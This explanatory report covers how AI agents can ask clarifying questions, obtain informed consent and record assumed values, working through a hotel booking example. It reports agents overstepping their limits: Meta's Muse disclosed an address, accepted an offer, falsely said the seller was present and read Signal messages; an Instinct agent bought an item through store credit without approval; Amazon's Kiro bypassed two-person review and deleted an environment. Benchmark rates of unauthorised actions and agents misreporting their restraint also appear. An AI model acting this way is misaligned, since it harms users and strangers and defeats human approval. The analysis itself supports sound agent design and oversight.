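Batching questions interrupts the user less often, but the answer to one question may make another unnecessary. Suppose each interruption costs the user $4 and each question costs another $1 of their time. Asking two questions together then costs $6. Asking them one at a time costs $5 for the first, plus $5 for the second if the agent still needs to ask it. If p is the chance that it does, asking one at a time costs $5 + $5p on average, so batching is cheaper when p is above 20%.

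For the hotel, the agent should ask about the event first, in a separate question, because the rates and nights it could offer depend on the answer. It can then ask about the rate and the extra night together. Dozens of low-value questions would still be a burden in one batch, and people who get too many requests may stop reading them.

### How products carry a question

Microsoft's pattern describes what a user should see. The software also needs a way to send a program's question to the user. In the Model Context Protocol, a server is a program that supplies tools, such as a hotel's booking service, and a client is the application the user uses to work with the model. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines how a server can ask the user for information through the client.

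In form mode, the server sends a description of the fields and a message explaining why it needs the information. A field can hold text, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, and the server can set limits such as a minimum number of nights. The client builds the form and checks the answers before sending them. The protocol doesn't allow nested forms, so a question that depends on an earlier answer usually has to wait for another round.

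A server must not use a form to ask for passwords, access tokens, payment credentials or similar secrets, though it may use one to ask for a name or an email address. For secrets it must use URL mode, in which the client shows the user the address of a web page and opens it only if they agree. What the user types on that page does not pass through the client or the model. The booking service could use a form to ask "company card or personal card?", but it would have to send the user to a web page for the card number.

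The client must show which server sent the request, let users review and change their answers before sending them, and provide clear ways to decline or cancel. These rules help only if the client follows them and the user checks the server's name. A malicious server can still put a password field in a form and label it "booking reference".

Each reply to the server includes one of three actions. They fit the loop like this:

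| Reply | What the user did | What the hotel agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Submitted the form | Check the answer and use it |
| Decline | Explicitly refused | Offer an alternative, such as letting the user book the room themselves |
| Cancel | Closed the form without choosing | Ask again later, within the limit on rounds |
| Nothing | Left the form open, or never saw it | Wait, take an authorised reversible step, or stop |

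The last row is not one of the protocol's actions, so developers have to set their own deadline. In URL mode, unlike in a form, "accept" shows only that the user agreed to open the page. They may have closed it without entering card details.

The Agent Client Protocol (2026), a standard for communication between agents and the applications people use them in, finalised a similar feature in July 2026. It lets the agent itself ask the user, with the same three actions. Agents must treat any action they don't recognise as a cancellation, which prevents a software fault from being taken as consent. If one value in a form is unexpected, only that value becomes invalid, so a user who enters an impossible date may not have to choose the room again.

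#### Pausing without losing the thread

Model Context Protocol servers used to be able to send the client a question while handling a tool call. The protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) removed this method in July, breaking compatibility with older software. The server now ends the call by returning its question. It can also return a token that records its progress, according to the protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide for Python developers. The client asks the user, then repeats the original call with the answer and any token.

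This fits the loop well because the server doesn't have to store anything about the user during the pause, and it can check the whole request again when the answer arrives. If the answer makes more information necessary, the server can return another question.

A server's question covers only what that server needs, though. The booking service can ask about the rate, but it has no information showing that the user meant the other Cambridge. Its owner may also want to sell something. A server can give any field a default, and clients that support defaults should fill it in before the user sees the form. Preset options can strongly influence people, so a default of "breakfast included" partly makes the choice for the user. A designer who wants the user to decide should leave material fields blank.

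#### The question tool in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the questions and sends them through a tool named AskUserQuestion. Each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and a question can let the user select more than one option. The developer's application displays the questions and returns the answers. It can also show a mock-up beside each option, which helps when the choice is between page layouts, for example.

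An "Other" choice is important because the number of options is limited, but the developer has to add it and pass on whatever the user types. The user can also dismiss the questions and write a general reply, such as "wait, wrong project". This reaches the model as a separate message, so the application doesn't have to fit it into one of the answers.

By default, the agent waits indefinitely for an answer to its question. If the program can't run for that long, the developer can let it exit and resume later from a saved session. Waiting is safe for a code change but may be expensive when booking a hotel room.

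Developers can also accidentally remove the agent's ability to ask clarifying questions by giving it a restricted list of tools that leaves out AskUserQuestion. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a job, can't use the tool at all, so a subagent that finds a gap has to report it to the main agent or guess.

### Training models to ask useful questions

A well-designed form can still contain a poor question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a training method that rewards a model separately for asking at the right time and for asking something useful.

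One example is a question about a table in a company's accounts: "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table has figures for 2018 and 2019. A model without the training asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user only repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly.

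To reward useful questions, Li and colleagues compare how probable the correct answer looks with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(answer | conversation without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The model's reward is 0.3 times the gain, with upper and lower limits. Deng and colleagues gave their clarifier a similar reward, but based it on the user's stated goal instead of the final answer.

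The reward for timing uses labels that people gave the questions in advance:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear question | −0.30 | 0 |

Li and colleagues tested the method on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user. The score below, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one. All rows use the same 7-billion-parameter model.

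| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful questions | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for timing | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

With only a prompt, the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. A version trained to imitate example conversations that included clarifications never asked. The timing reward made the biggest difference to whether the model asked. Without it, the model's questions also failed about twice as often, frequently because it answered its own question without waiting for the user.

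The improvement in timing is less impressive than the percentages suggest, because only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 PACIFIC questions, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 60% of its requests would be unnecessary. Removing the reward for useful questions would cut the unnecessary requests to about 140, perhaps because the reward for a very informative reply can fully offset the penalty for asking.

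The model asked much less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't seen in training, at 5.6% and 9.4%. But these results don't show how the method would work for an agent that spends money, because a wrong answer about a table does little harm and the simulated user always knew the right one. The method's penalty for failing to ask, like Deng and colleagues' reward, ignores how serious the mistake is. Li and colleagues also trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

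#### Fetching the right cup

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that has to ask questions while it acts. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a simulated robot receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. It has to explore the rooms, find the candidates and determine which one the user wants. It may ask only yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size.

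The robot earned rewards for completing the task, for reaching intermediate steps, and for each question that helped identify the object. It lost reward for each question over a set limit. A language model given full information about the home had determined beforehand which questions were useful.

Ramrakhya and colleagues tested the robot in homes it hadn't seen, first on familiar kinds of task and then on new ones that needed more questions. The last column gives the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed.

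| Agent | Success, familiar tasks | Success, new tasks | Questions compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o using camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| Small model trained by imitation | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Small model with rewards for steps only | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 / 2.9 |
| Small model with rewards for steps and useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 / 2.5 |
| GPT-4o with a complete written map and examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 / 1.9 |

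The small model asked more questions but succeeded less often without a reward for useful questions. As with CIGAsk, the number of questions and their quality were separate problems. Much of the difficulty seems to have been finding the cups, since GPT-4o did very well when it knew where everything was (last row).

A model rewarded only for finishing the task asked no questions and never succeeded. It probably learned nothing, because it had no successes to learn from, so this result may not support the theory that such rewards teach agents to guess.

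Even the best-trained small model asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed. The yes-or-no format raises the number further. Asking about four equally likely cups one at a time takes 2.25 questions on average, while listing all four takes one question. When Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed more questions, the success rate rose, but so did the number of questions relative to the minimum. A limit on rounds therefore trades a higher success rate for fewer questions, and different users would choose different limits.

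### What it is like to work with an agent

Simulated users answer immediately and never get annoyed. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 real people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants used chatbots often but were new to agents. Each spent about 20 minutes on each of two tasks, chosen from planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

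Several participants expected questions that the agent didn't ask. One, who was planning a holiday, trusted the agent less because it hadn't asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza. Bed type looked like a safe default in the hotel example, but this participant expected to be asked about it, so a designer shouldn't assume that a parameter is immaterial just because most people wouldn't mind.

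Another participant described how both sides can miss a gap: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Many felt their first instruction had to be perfect and worried about what would happen if it wasn't. Some wanted to choose their own flights because they couldn't easily explain how they weighed air miles against stops and departure times. A question with concrete options would help, since recognising a good flight is easier than describing one.

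The requests the agents did make could be confusing. Operator repeatedly asked people to "Take Over" so they could sign in to Google Slides. One person thought Operator was asking them to make the slides themselves, and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Operator needed to explain what it was asking for, why, and what it would do afterwards.

Some participants wanted regular progress updates and others wanted only the finished result, but both groups had trouble finding the important points in the agents' long logs. If an agent asks a question in the middle of such a log, the user may miss it and not reply. When Operator got stuck, it often froze without an error message, and some people didn't realise anything was wrong. A paused agent therefore has to look different from one that is working or has failed.

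Shome and colleagues recommend that agents ask users about their preferences at the start of a session, including how much the agent may do alone, and let users edit the plan before carrying it out. They didn't test either idea. The study can't show how often agents fail to ask, because it was small and identified types of problems instead of counting them. Participants generally completed their tasks and gave the agents good ratings, though the researchers had deliberately picked easy tasks.

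### Acting first and checking afterwards

People don't always ask before they act either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studies 100 conversations from a building game based on Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't touch anything. The other, the builder, placed the blocks following the architect's instructions.

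When an instruction contained an ambiguous reference, such as "the previous one", builders usually picked a meaning and started building, then asked "like that?" and fixed any mistakes. When an instruction was underspecified because a value was missing, they were more likely to ask first, for example "what color blocks?"

Builders sometimes asked a question that could make several later instructions unnecessary, such as "Are we repeating the structure?" Asking which conference a hotel is for has the same advantage.

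Madge and colleagues gave the same conversations to several language models, which asked about ambiguous references more often than the human builders did. The builders asked directly about none of the 16 ambiguous references to objects or places in the game, while the best model asked about five. For instance, it asked which end of a row of red blocks was "the red end".

These numbers are too small to show that models are more careful than people. The comparison was also uneven, because the models' prompt required them to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, while the human builders had no such requirement. The models were fairly old and small, and the study didn't measure whether their questions would have helped.

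The builders' habit makes sense in the game because blocks are easy to remove and the architect, who is watching, can object within seconds. But the habit sometimes wasted effort. One builder, told to do the same thing "on the other side," guessed how to mirror the structure and had to redo much of it.

An agent can use the same approach when drafting. For example, it can fill in the whole hotel booking, show it to the user and ask "like this?" before paying, which spares the user several separate questions. But the approach relies on the user checking the draft as closely as the architect watched the blocks.

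## What a human's consent covers

When a user says "yes" to a booking, it isn't obvious what they have agreed to. They may have looked at a draft and read only the hotel's name, or they may have approved the whole job an hour earlier, before the agent had found any hotels.

A user who types "Book me a hotel in Cambridge" means that they would accept some booking that fits those words, but not necessarily every one. If 40 available rooms fit the instruction and the user would be happy with only six of them, the instruction is a poor reason for the agent to book one of the other 34.

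But nobody could delegate anything if they had to agree to every value separately. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of American agency law, gives a human agent authority for acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. A hotel can't take a booking without a guest's name, so a user who asks for a booking has agreed to the agent supplying one. The choice of bed is usually incidental. Giving up the right to cancel is harder to justify this way, since the agent could have booked a room without doing so. A sensible rule is that a user who agrees to a task also agrees to whatever it requires and to the immaterial details. The user must agree to a material value separately unless it falls inside a delegation envelope.

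### What an approval has to show

To give an informed approval, the user needs to see four things: the action, the material values, which of those values the agent assumed, and whether the action can be undone. "Allow the booking tool to run?" shows none of them. Here is a request that shows all four:

> Should I book the Station Hotel in Cambridge, England, and pay £360 now? You asked for three nights from 18 May for the statistics workshop, at the cheaper rate. I assumed that the room is for one guest and that I should pay with your company card. You won't get a refund if your plans change, but the same room costs £420 with free cancellation until 15 May.

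The first line makes clear that the agent will pay, which "confirm your stay" might not. The user already knows what they told the agent, so a separate line for assumptions lets them focus on the two values they have never seen. Reading "one guest" would remind them of a colleague sharing the room. The last line should come from the hotel's terms. If the agent can't find any, it should say that the payment may be final.

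The user's approval then covers only those values. If the price rises to £375 before the agent pays, the user hasn't approved the new price. Software can enforce this by storing the approved values and comparing them with the final tool call. A signed payment mandate lets other parties to the payment make a similar check.

Timing limits a yes too. A user who approves something during set-up can't be informed about a price that nobody has offered yet.

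### "Always" on a Marketplace listing

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. By his account, Muse accepted an offer on his Logitech keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup, all without asking him.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account, and Robb learned of the deal late that night.

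In Meta's first public response, David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that when Meta had investigated similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this statement alongside Robb's denial. Singleton was describing other users' cases, not Robb's, and had only just contacted Robb to investigate.

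The investigation found that Robb had misjudged a permission he gave during set-up. Muse had offered to message buyers with either one-off or permanent permission, and he chose "Allow Always", assuming that Muse would still check with him before sharing his address or accepting an offer. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story, also traces the disclosure to this permission. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech account of the case, adds that the messages followed a template containing the pickup address he had entered himself.

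Meta then said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, according to both SMARTmania and Mint. Both also report that Meta promised to make the permission clearer, though SMARTmania's source for this is Robb. These accounts of Meta's position are second-hand, but they don't contradict Robb's complaint, because Muse could have stayed within its settings while Robb misunderstood what those settings allowed.

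NDTV Profit reports that the keyboard was listed at CA$15, while Mint reports that Muse accepted an offer of $600. The higher figure is hard to believe for a keyboard that sells new for around $100, and it may belong to another item. The case is therefore poor evidence of how Muse negotiates, even though Robb complained of a "lowball price". A pricing mistake on a different item is better documented. Muse seemed to suggest that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press. Because Robb had already set the minimum, Muse was not free to choose a lower one.

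Robb's permission covered sending Marketplace messages, whatever their content. A message can accept a price, reveal an address, set a time or claim that someone is at home, and Robb allowed all four by pressing "Always" once. Meta does treat sending messages as a sensitive action that needs permission, according to another Mint article on the case. The article attributes the problem to the difference between permitting a task and approving an action, since a user can let an agent run a conversation without approving every decision made in it.

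Of the four, the address is the easiest to defend. Robb had entered it for pickups, and a buyer needs it to collect a keyboard, but only once the seller has accepted the deal. The price is harder to defend, because no offer existed when Robb gave the permission.

Meta could keep "Always" for messages that don't commit the seller to anything, such as "yes, it's still available", and require approval for any that accept an offer, give an address or set a time. A program can easily search a message for a stored address. Recognising an acceptance is harder, because "see you at eight, then" may be one, so the software would need a model, which will sometimes be wrong.

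Robb's approval would not have helped the buyer tell whether he was talking to a person. Robb suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". With that label, the buyer might have hesitated to rely on "I'm here".

### A purchase without a card

After returning a swimsuit, Annica Benning asked her agent, from a startup called Instinct, what else the same shop had that might suit her. It replied with a link where she could approve what it had picked. By her account she never did, yet an email arrived confirming that the agent had bought a bikini, and she couldn't cancel the order.

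In Mint's October 2026 article, she explains that Instinct sends an approval link for anything paid by credit card, and that the agent could get around the link because this purchase used store credit. The article includes no reply from Instinct, and her account doesn't explain why the agent sent her a link anyway. Perhaps that link let her choose the item, and a separate one normally authorises the payment. The link may also have been meant to stop the purchase but failed to do so.

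If Benning is right, the check depended on the method of payment. That probably works most of the time, because most online purchases use a card. It fails for gift cards, loyalty points and anything else of value that isn't a card payment. The same agent also booked a restaurant table on an evening when she had other plans. The reservation carried a no-show fee of $50 a head, so she could end up owing money even though nothing was charged when the agent booked.

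Benning had asked only to see some alternatives, so she hadn't agreed to the agent buying anything. An approval step should have caught the agent's misreading, but according to her, that step depended on a fact about the payment unrelated to what she wanted.

A developer can attach the check in several places:

| When the software asks | What gets past it |
|---|---|
| At the start of the task | Every value that comes up later |
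| The first time the agent uses a tool | Later uses with different consequences, as with Robb's messages |
| When the agent charges a card | Store credit, points, and reservations with a no-show fee |
| When money, data or a promise is about to leave the user's control | Effects that the software doesn't recognise |

The last position fits the purpose of approval best. It also takes the most work to build, because the developer has to know what each tool can do. For purchases, the developer can send every order through a single function that asks for approval before it checks the payment method.

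### How often agents go past the instruction

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed what a user has asked for when nothing stops them. The overall rate on its test, AuthorizationBench, is 19.2%, which matches the "one in five" in the title of the SmarterArticles blog post. The rates for ordinary pressures and malicious instructions that the post summarised also come from this test.

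The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and turned each into a task. They then varied the setting, the pressure on the agent or the harm at stake, which brought the total to 286 tasks. Each task has what they call an authorization contract, which consists of the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that go beyond it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The instruction covers reading the forum but not posting the user's code there.

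The test environment leaves the forbidden action available, because being able to delete a file doesn't mean having permission to. It also leaves an authorised way to finish the job. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but never volunteers what the limits are.

Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a human who labelled 100 of them agreed with it about whether the model had overstepped in 97. The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Overall, it was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

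Agents sometimes finished the job but went beyond their instructions. Of the 6,327 completed runs, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. A test that checked only whether the agent sold the keyboard would miss those actions.

Agents also overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action directly harmed safety or privacy. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, the rate was 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits what *AgentAbstain* found for committing actions.

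Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. But agents were not randomly assigned to consult the user, so differences between tasks may explain some of the gap. An agent may be more likely to ask when a limit is easy to see, and less likely to cross such a limit whether or not it asks.

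Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what they authorised in one of them. That claim is too strong for everyday use, given how they chose the tasks. But the judge counted only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so it may have missed others.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A user can also give a permission that is reasonable at the time and then forget it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "overextension of delegated authority", in which permission given for one purpose gradually extends to others without anyone renewing or narrowing it.

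The paper sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure and counts some incidents under more than one. Overextension appears in 44 incidents, and a related failure, boundary violation, appears in 261. A boundary violation occurs when an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. Robb's case looks more like a boundary violation, because the permission never became broader after the first day.

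The paper's main example of overextension is Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which was assigned to fix a bug in December 2025 and inherited an engineer's elevated access. Changes to the live system normally needed approval from two people, but the inherited access let Kiro skip that step. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon had granted the access for the engineer's role, but it still worked when Kiro was making the decisions.

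Agents that took the lead accounted for 28 of the 44 cases but only about a third of all the incidents, so overextension was more common among them in this collection. The other 16 cases involved systems that a person directed at each step. Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from such counts, because the databases contain only what people reported. They also checked 280 of the records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection, all of which fit the existing categories.

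A permission can also reach further than its name suggests. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*, citing a Reuters investigation, describes a Meta employee whose AI agent, Muse, reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She had not given Muse access to other apps. Reuters reproduced the problem with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On Android phones, Muse could read the messages through the permission to see notifications that it had received during set-up. A Meta spokesman called the examples isolated and attributed many of the employees' complaints to hallucinations that Meta had since fixed. Hallucination can't explain the notification route, because Reuters reproduced it.

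A user can consent to an agent reading their own side of a conversation, but they can't consent for the other person. If a user is messaging their sister, for example, she may not know the agent exists and hasn't agreed to let it read what she wrote.

The obvious remedy is narrower permissions that expire. Muse already allows this to some extent. Users can limit a permission to a task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But if one button is labelled "Always", a busy person will often press it. "Until this listing closes" would have been a better default for Robb, although it wouldn't have stopped Muse from accepting an offer that same day.

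### When people stop reading

Narrow permissions produce more requests, and people who get too many may approve them without looking. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Techlicious, which cites the figure, says Anthropic connects it with "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate could reflect either careful review or fatigue. Users would approve 93% of requests if 7 in every 100 were bad and they rejected exactly those, but also if 14 were bad and they rejected only half of those. To tell the two cases apart, a company has to measure how often users approve requests they should have refused. It could plant some harmless but clearly wrong requests and count the approvals, though this would use up more of the attention it is trying to protect.

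Reducing the number of prompts is one response. Meta's executives told Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve by reflex, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets previously authorised, lower-risk ones proceed. An invented example shows when this helps. Say an agent takes 100 actions a day, two of them harmful. If it asks about all 100 and the user reads 30% of the requests properly, the user catches 0.6 harmful actions a day on average. If it asks about only ten and the user reads 80% of those, the result depends on how well the agent chooses the ten:

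| Share of harmful actions among the ten requests | Harmful actions caught per day |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.44 |
| 60% | 0.96 |
| 37.5% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.32 |

Asking about fewer actions therefore catches more harmful ones, as long as the actions selected for approval include at least 37.5% of the harmful ones. Robb's case shows how the selection can miss one. If the software treats a message as routine because the user once allowed messages, it won't ask before sending one that accepts an offer.

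Automatic screening is a second response. Anthropic has added an "auto mode" to Claude Code, which it presents as a safer way to skip permissions. A screening program can check every action without getting tired, and it works well for blocking actions that almost any user would refuse, such as sending passwords to a stranger. It is less useful when the right choice depends on a preference the user hasn't expressed. For example, it could correctly classify booking a £360 non-refundable room as safe, and let the agent book a room that the user would have turned down.

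The agent can use the remaining prompts to ask about material values. "Company card or personal card?" is harder to answer by reflex than "Allow payment?", because the user has to choose between two options instead of just pressing yes. These questions have to stay rare, because a user who gets forty of them a day will probably learn to press the first option.

Wang and colleagues list four ways even a well-chosen approval step can fail: the agent skips the step, the step is missing for the one operation that matters, the agent inherits the authority of the person it was meant to check with, or the person approves without reading. Asking for approval less often helps mainly with the last. Benning's purchase seems to be an example of the second and the Kiro case an example of the third, and neither had much to do with tired users.

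### What the law counts as agreement

European data protection law already distinguishes consent to a task from consent to what comes with it. Under Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under the regulation's recitals, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. Article 7 requires the organisation using the data to be able to show that it obtained consent, and lets the person withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

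The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this standard in *Planet49* (2019). A German company ran an online lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies, small files that let advertisers track what people do online. The court held that a pre-ticked box doesn't produce valid consent, because someone who leaves it ticked may not have read the text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't consent to the cookies either, because consent has to be specific. This is close to the rule that booking a room isn't agreement to every value in the booking.

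A hotel doesn't need a guest's consent to use their name when providing the room, because the contract requires it. Marketing emails generally do need consent, but the EU's ePrivacy Directive lets businesses email existing customers about similar products if those customers get a clear chance to object. An agent that leaves a pre-ticked marketing box alone may miss the user's chance to object, even where the tick wouldn't count as consent.

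Similarly, Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader to get the consumer's express consent for any payment on top of the price of the main service. If the trader instead relied on a default that the consumer had to reject, such as a pre-ticked box for breakfast, the consumer can get that payment back. The protection only covers people acting outside their trade or profession, so it may not apply to a hotel booking for a work conference.

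Article 8 of the same directive comes close to setting the conditions for informed approval. Just before a consumer places an online order that costs money, the trader must show the main features and the total price, and the button must make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay. The trader doesn't have to show which values an agent assumed, because the rule was written for a person reading the page.

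Agents make these rules harder to apply. Suppose the breakfast box starts out empty and the agent ticks it because it guesses that the user eats breakfast. The hotel sees an active choice, whereas Article 22 was written for cases where the trader infers consent from its own default. If the agent ticks a marketing box, consent is doubtful because the user expressed no wish, but the hotel's records look the same as if the user had clicked. European courts have not settled how these rules apply to an agent's guesses. For now, a developer can avoid the problem by having the agent tick optional boxes only when the user tells it to.

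#### Undoing a mistake in the United States

The main American rule on such errors is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has enacted. Under UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 14 allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms.

Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes. Suppose a guest types 10 nights instead of 1 on a hotel's automated site, and the site offers no chance to prevent or correct the error. The guest can avoid the booking if, on learning of the mistake, they promptly tell the hotel they didn't intend it, return anything they received as the hotel reasonably instructs, and haven't benefited from the booking. The parties can't remove this right by contract. But a page that shows the order and lets the guest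 correct it will usually defeat the claim.

On its wording, the section covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent, so it doesn't cover mistakes by the user's own agent. If a user's agent books a hotel in the wrong Cambridge, the agent made the error, not the user. The hotel's site probably also showed a summary page, which the agent clicked through.

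Section 10 leaves such cases to the contract's terms and to other law, including the law of mistake. Under American contract law, one party's mistake generally excuses that party from the contract only if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A hotel that receives a normal booking for three nights has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the user would probably have to rely on the hotel's cancellation terms or make a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

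UETA treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. Its official comments also discuss programs that could learn and act autonomously, and suggest that courts might interpret the definition of an electronic agent with those abilities in mind. This leaves some room for argument, but it doesn't change whose error section 10 covers.

The result may differ when the seller supplies the agent. If a customer says "ten" to a shop's own assistant but means "two", and the assistant orders ten at once without showing the quantity, section 10 could apply. The customer has made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. If the customer says "two" and the assistant orders ten, section 10 still doesn't apply because the customer made no error, but they could argue that they never agreed to buy ten.

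## Recording and disclosing what was assumed

Suppose a shop's AI assistant orders ten of an item, but the customer remembers saying "two". The quantity may have come from the customer's slip, a preset on the order page or the model's guess, and the order looks the same in each case. Finding out which it was requires a record made at the time of the order.

An agent's *record* lists every value it used, for anyone who later investigates a complaint, an audit or a bug. Its *disclosure* is a short message to the user, who can often still change a wrong value. Designers should keep the two separate, because a single document would probably be too long for the user and leave out details an investigator needs. The software should generate the disclosure from the record, because a model writing it from memory may misreport what happened, like the agents that acted and then said they had held back.

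### What goes into the record

The record needs an entry for each parameter, with its name, the value the agent used, the alternatives it considered and the source of the value. The entry also names the rule that allowed the value and gives the rule's version number, because the company may have changed its travel policy by the time anybody asks. It also includes the time, how to undo the action, and whether a human saw the value before the agent acted. Software can only record that it displayed the value, which doesn't prove that anyone read it.

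In the hotel example, suppose the user has given the agent standing permission to book any refundable room under £180 a night on the company card. The agent asks which event the hotel is for, the user picks the statistics workshop in Cambridge, England, and the agent books a room without asking anything else. The record might look like this:

| Parameter | Value used | Alternatives considered | Source, and rule with version | Time | Shown before booking | How to undo |
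|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Cambridge, England | Cambridge, Massachusetts | User's answer | 10:02 | Yes | Cancel by 15 May |
| Nights | 18–21 May | Arriving on 17 May | Workshop dates in the calendar | 10:03 | No | Change the dates, if rooms are free |
| Price limit | Under £180 a night | None | Standing permission, version 2 | 10:03 | Yes, in the permission | Edit the permission |
| Rate | Refundable, £420 | Non-refundable, £360 | Standing permission, version 2 | 10:05 | No | Rebook at the cheaper rate |
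| Card | Company card | Personal card | Standing permission, version 2 | 10:05 | Yes, in the permission | Ask the hotel to charge another card |
| Bed | Double | Twin | Model's guess | 10:06 | No | Ask the hotel |
| Guests | 1 | None | Preset on the hotel's form | 10:06 | No | Ask the hotel (the price may change) |
| Marketing emails | No | Yes | Developer's default, version 5 | 10:06 | No | Sign up later |

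The number of guests wasn't on the original list of seven open parameters. The hotel's form already had a 1 in that field, and the agent left it there without considering alternatives. The guest count is recorded only because the software makes an entry for every field in the final booking, whether or not the model identified a gap. If the developer had asked the model to list its own assumptions, this one would probably be missing. A price limit has no field on the form, so the model or the permission system has to add its entry separately.

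A complete record is also sensitive. The entry for the nights points to the user's calendar, which may contain a hospital appointment in the same week. The software can store a reference to the calendar event instead of copying the calendar, and it can show the employer which card the agent charged without showing what the agent read.

The user gets only this:

> Booked: Station Hotel, Cambridge, England, 18–21 May, £420 on your company card.
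>
> I assumed one guest and paid £60 extra for free cancellation until 15 May. Change / Cancel / See all 8 values

A user who picked the wrong event can catch the mistake in the first line. The second line gives the assumptions most worth checking, and the full list follows.

### When to tell the user

An agent can disclose an assumption before it acts, along with the result, or in a log that the user may open later.

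| Moment | What the user can still do | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Change the value or stop the action | Irreversible actions | The agent has to wait for a reply |
| With the result | Undo or correct it | Reversible actions | The user may read it too late |
| In a later log | Find out what happened, complain, change a rule | Immaterial values, and evidence for disputes | It can't prevent the mistake |

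The agent only needs to disclose its assumptions with the result when it books the refundable room, but it would have had to disclose them in the approval request and wait for approval before booking the non-refundable room at £360.

If that notice is still unopened a few days before the cancellation deadline, the agent should send it again. Sending someone's address counts as irreversible even if the agent can delete the message, so the agent needs to check the recipient first.

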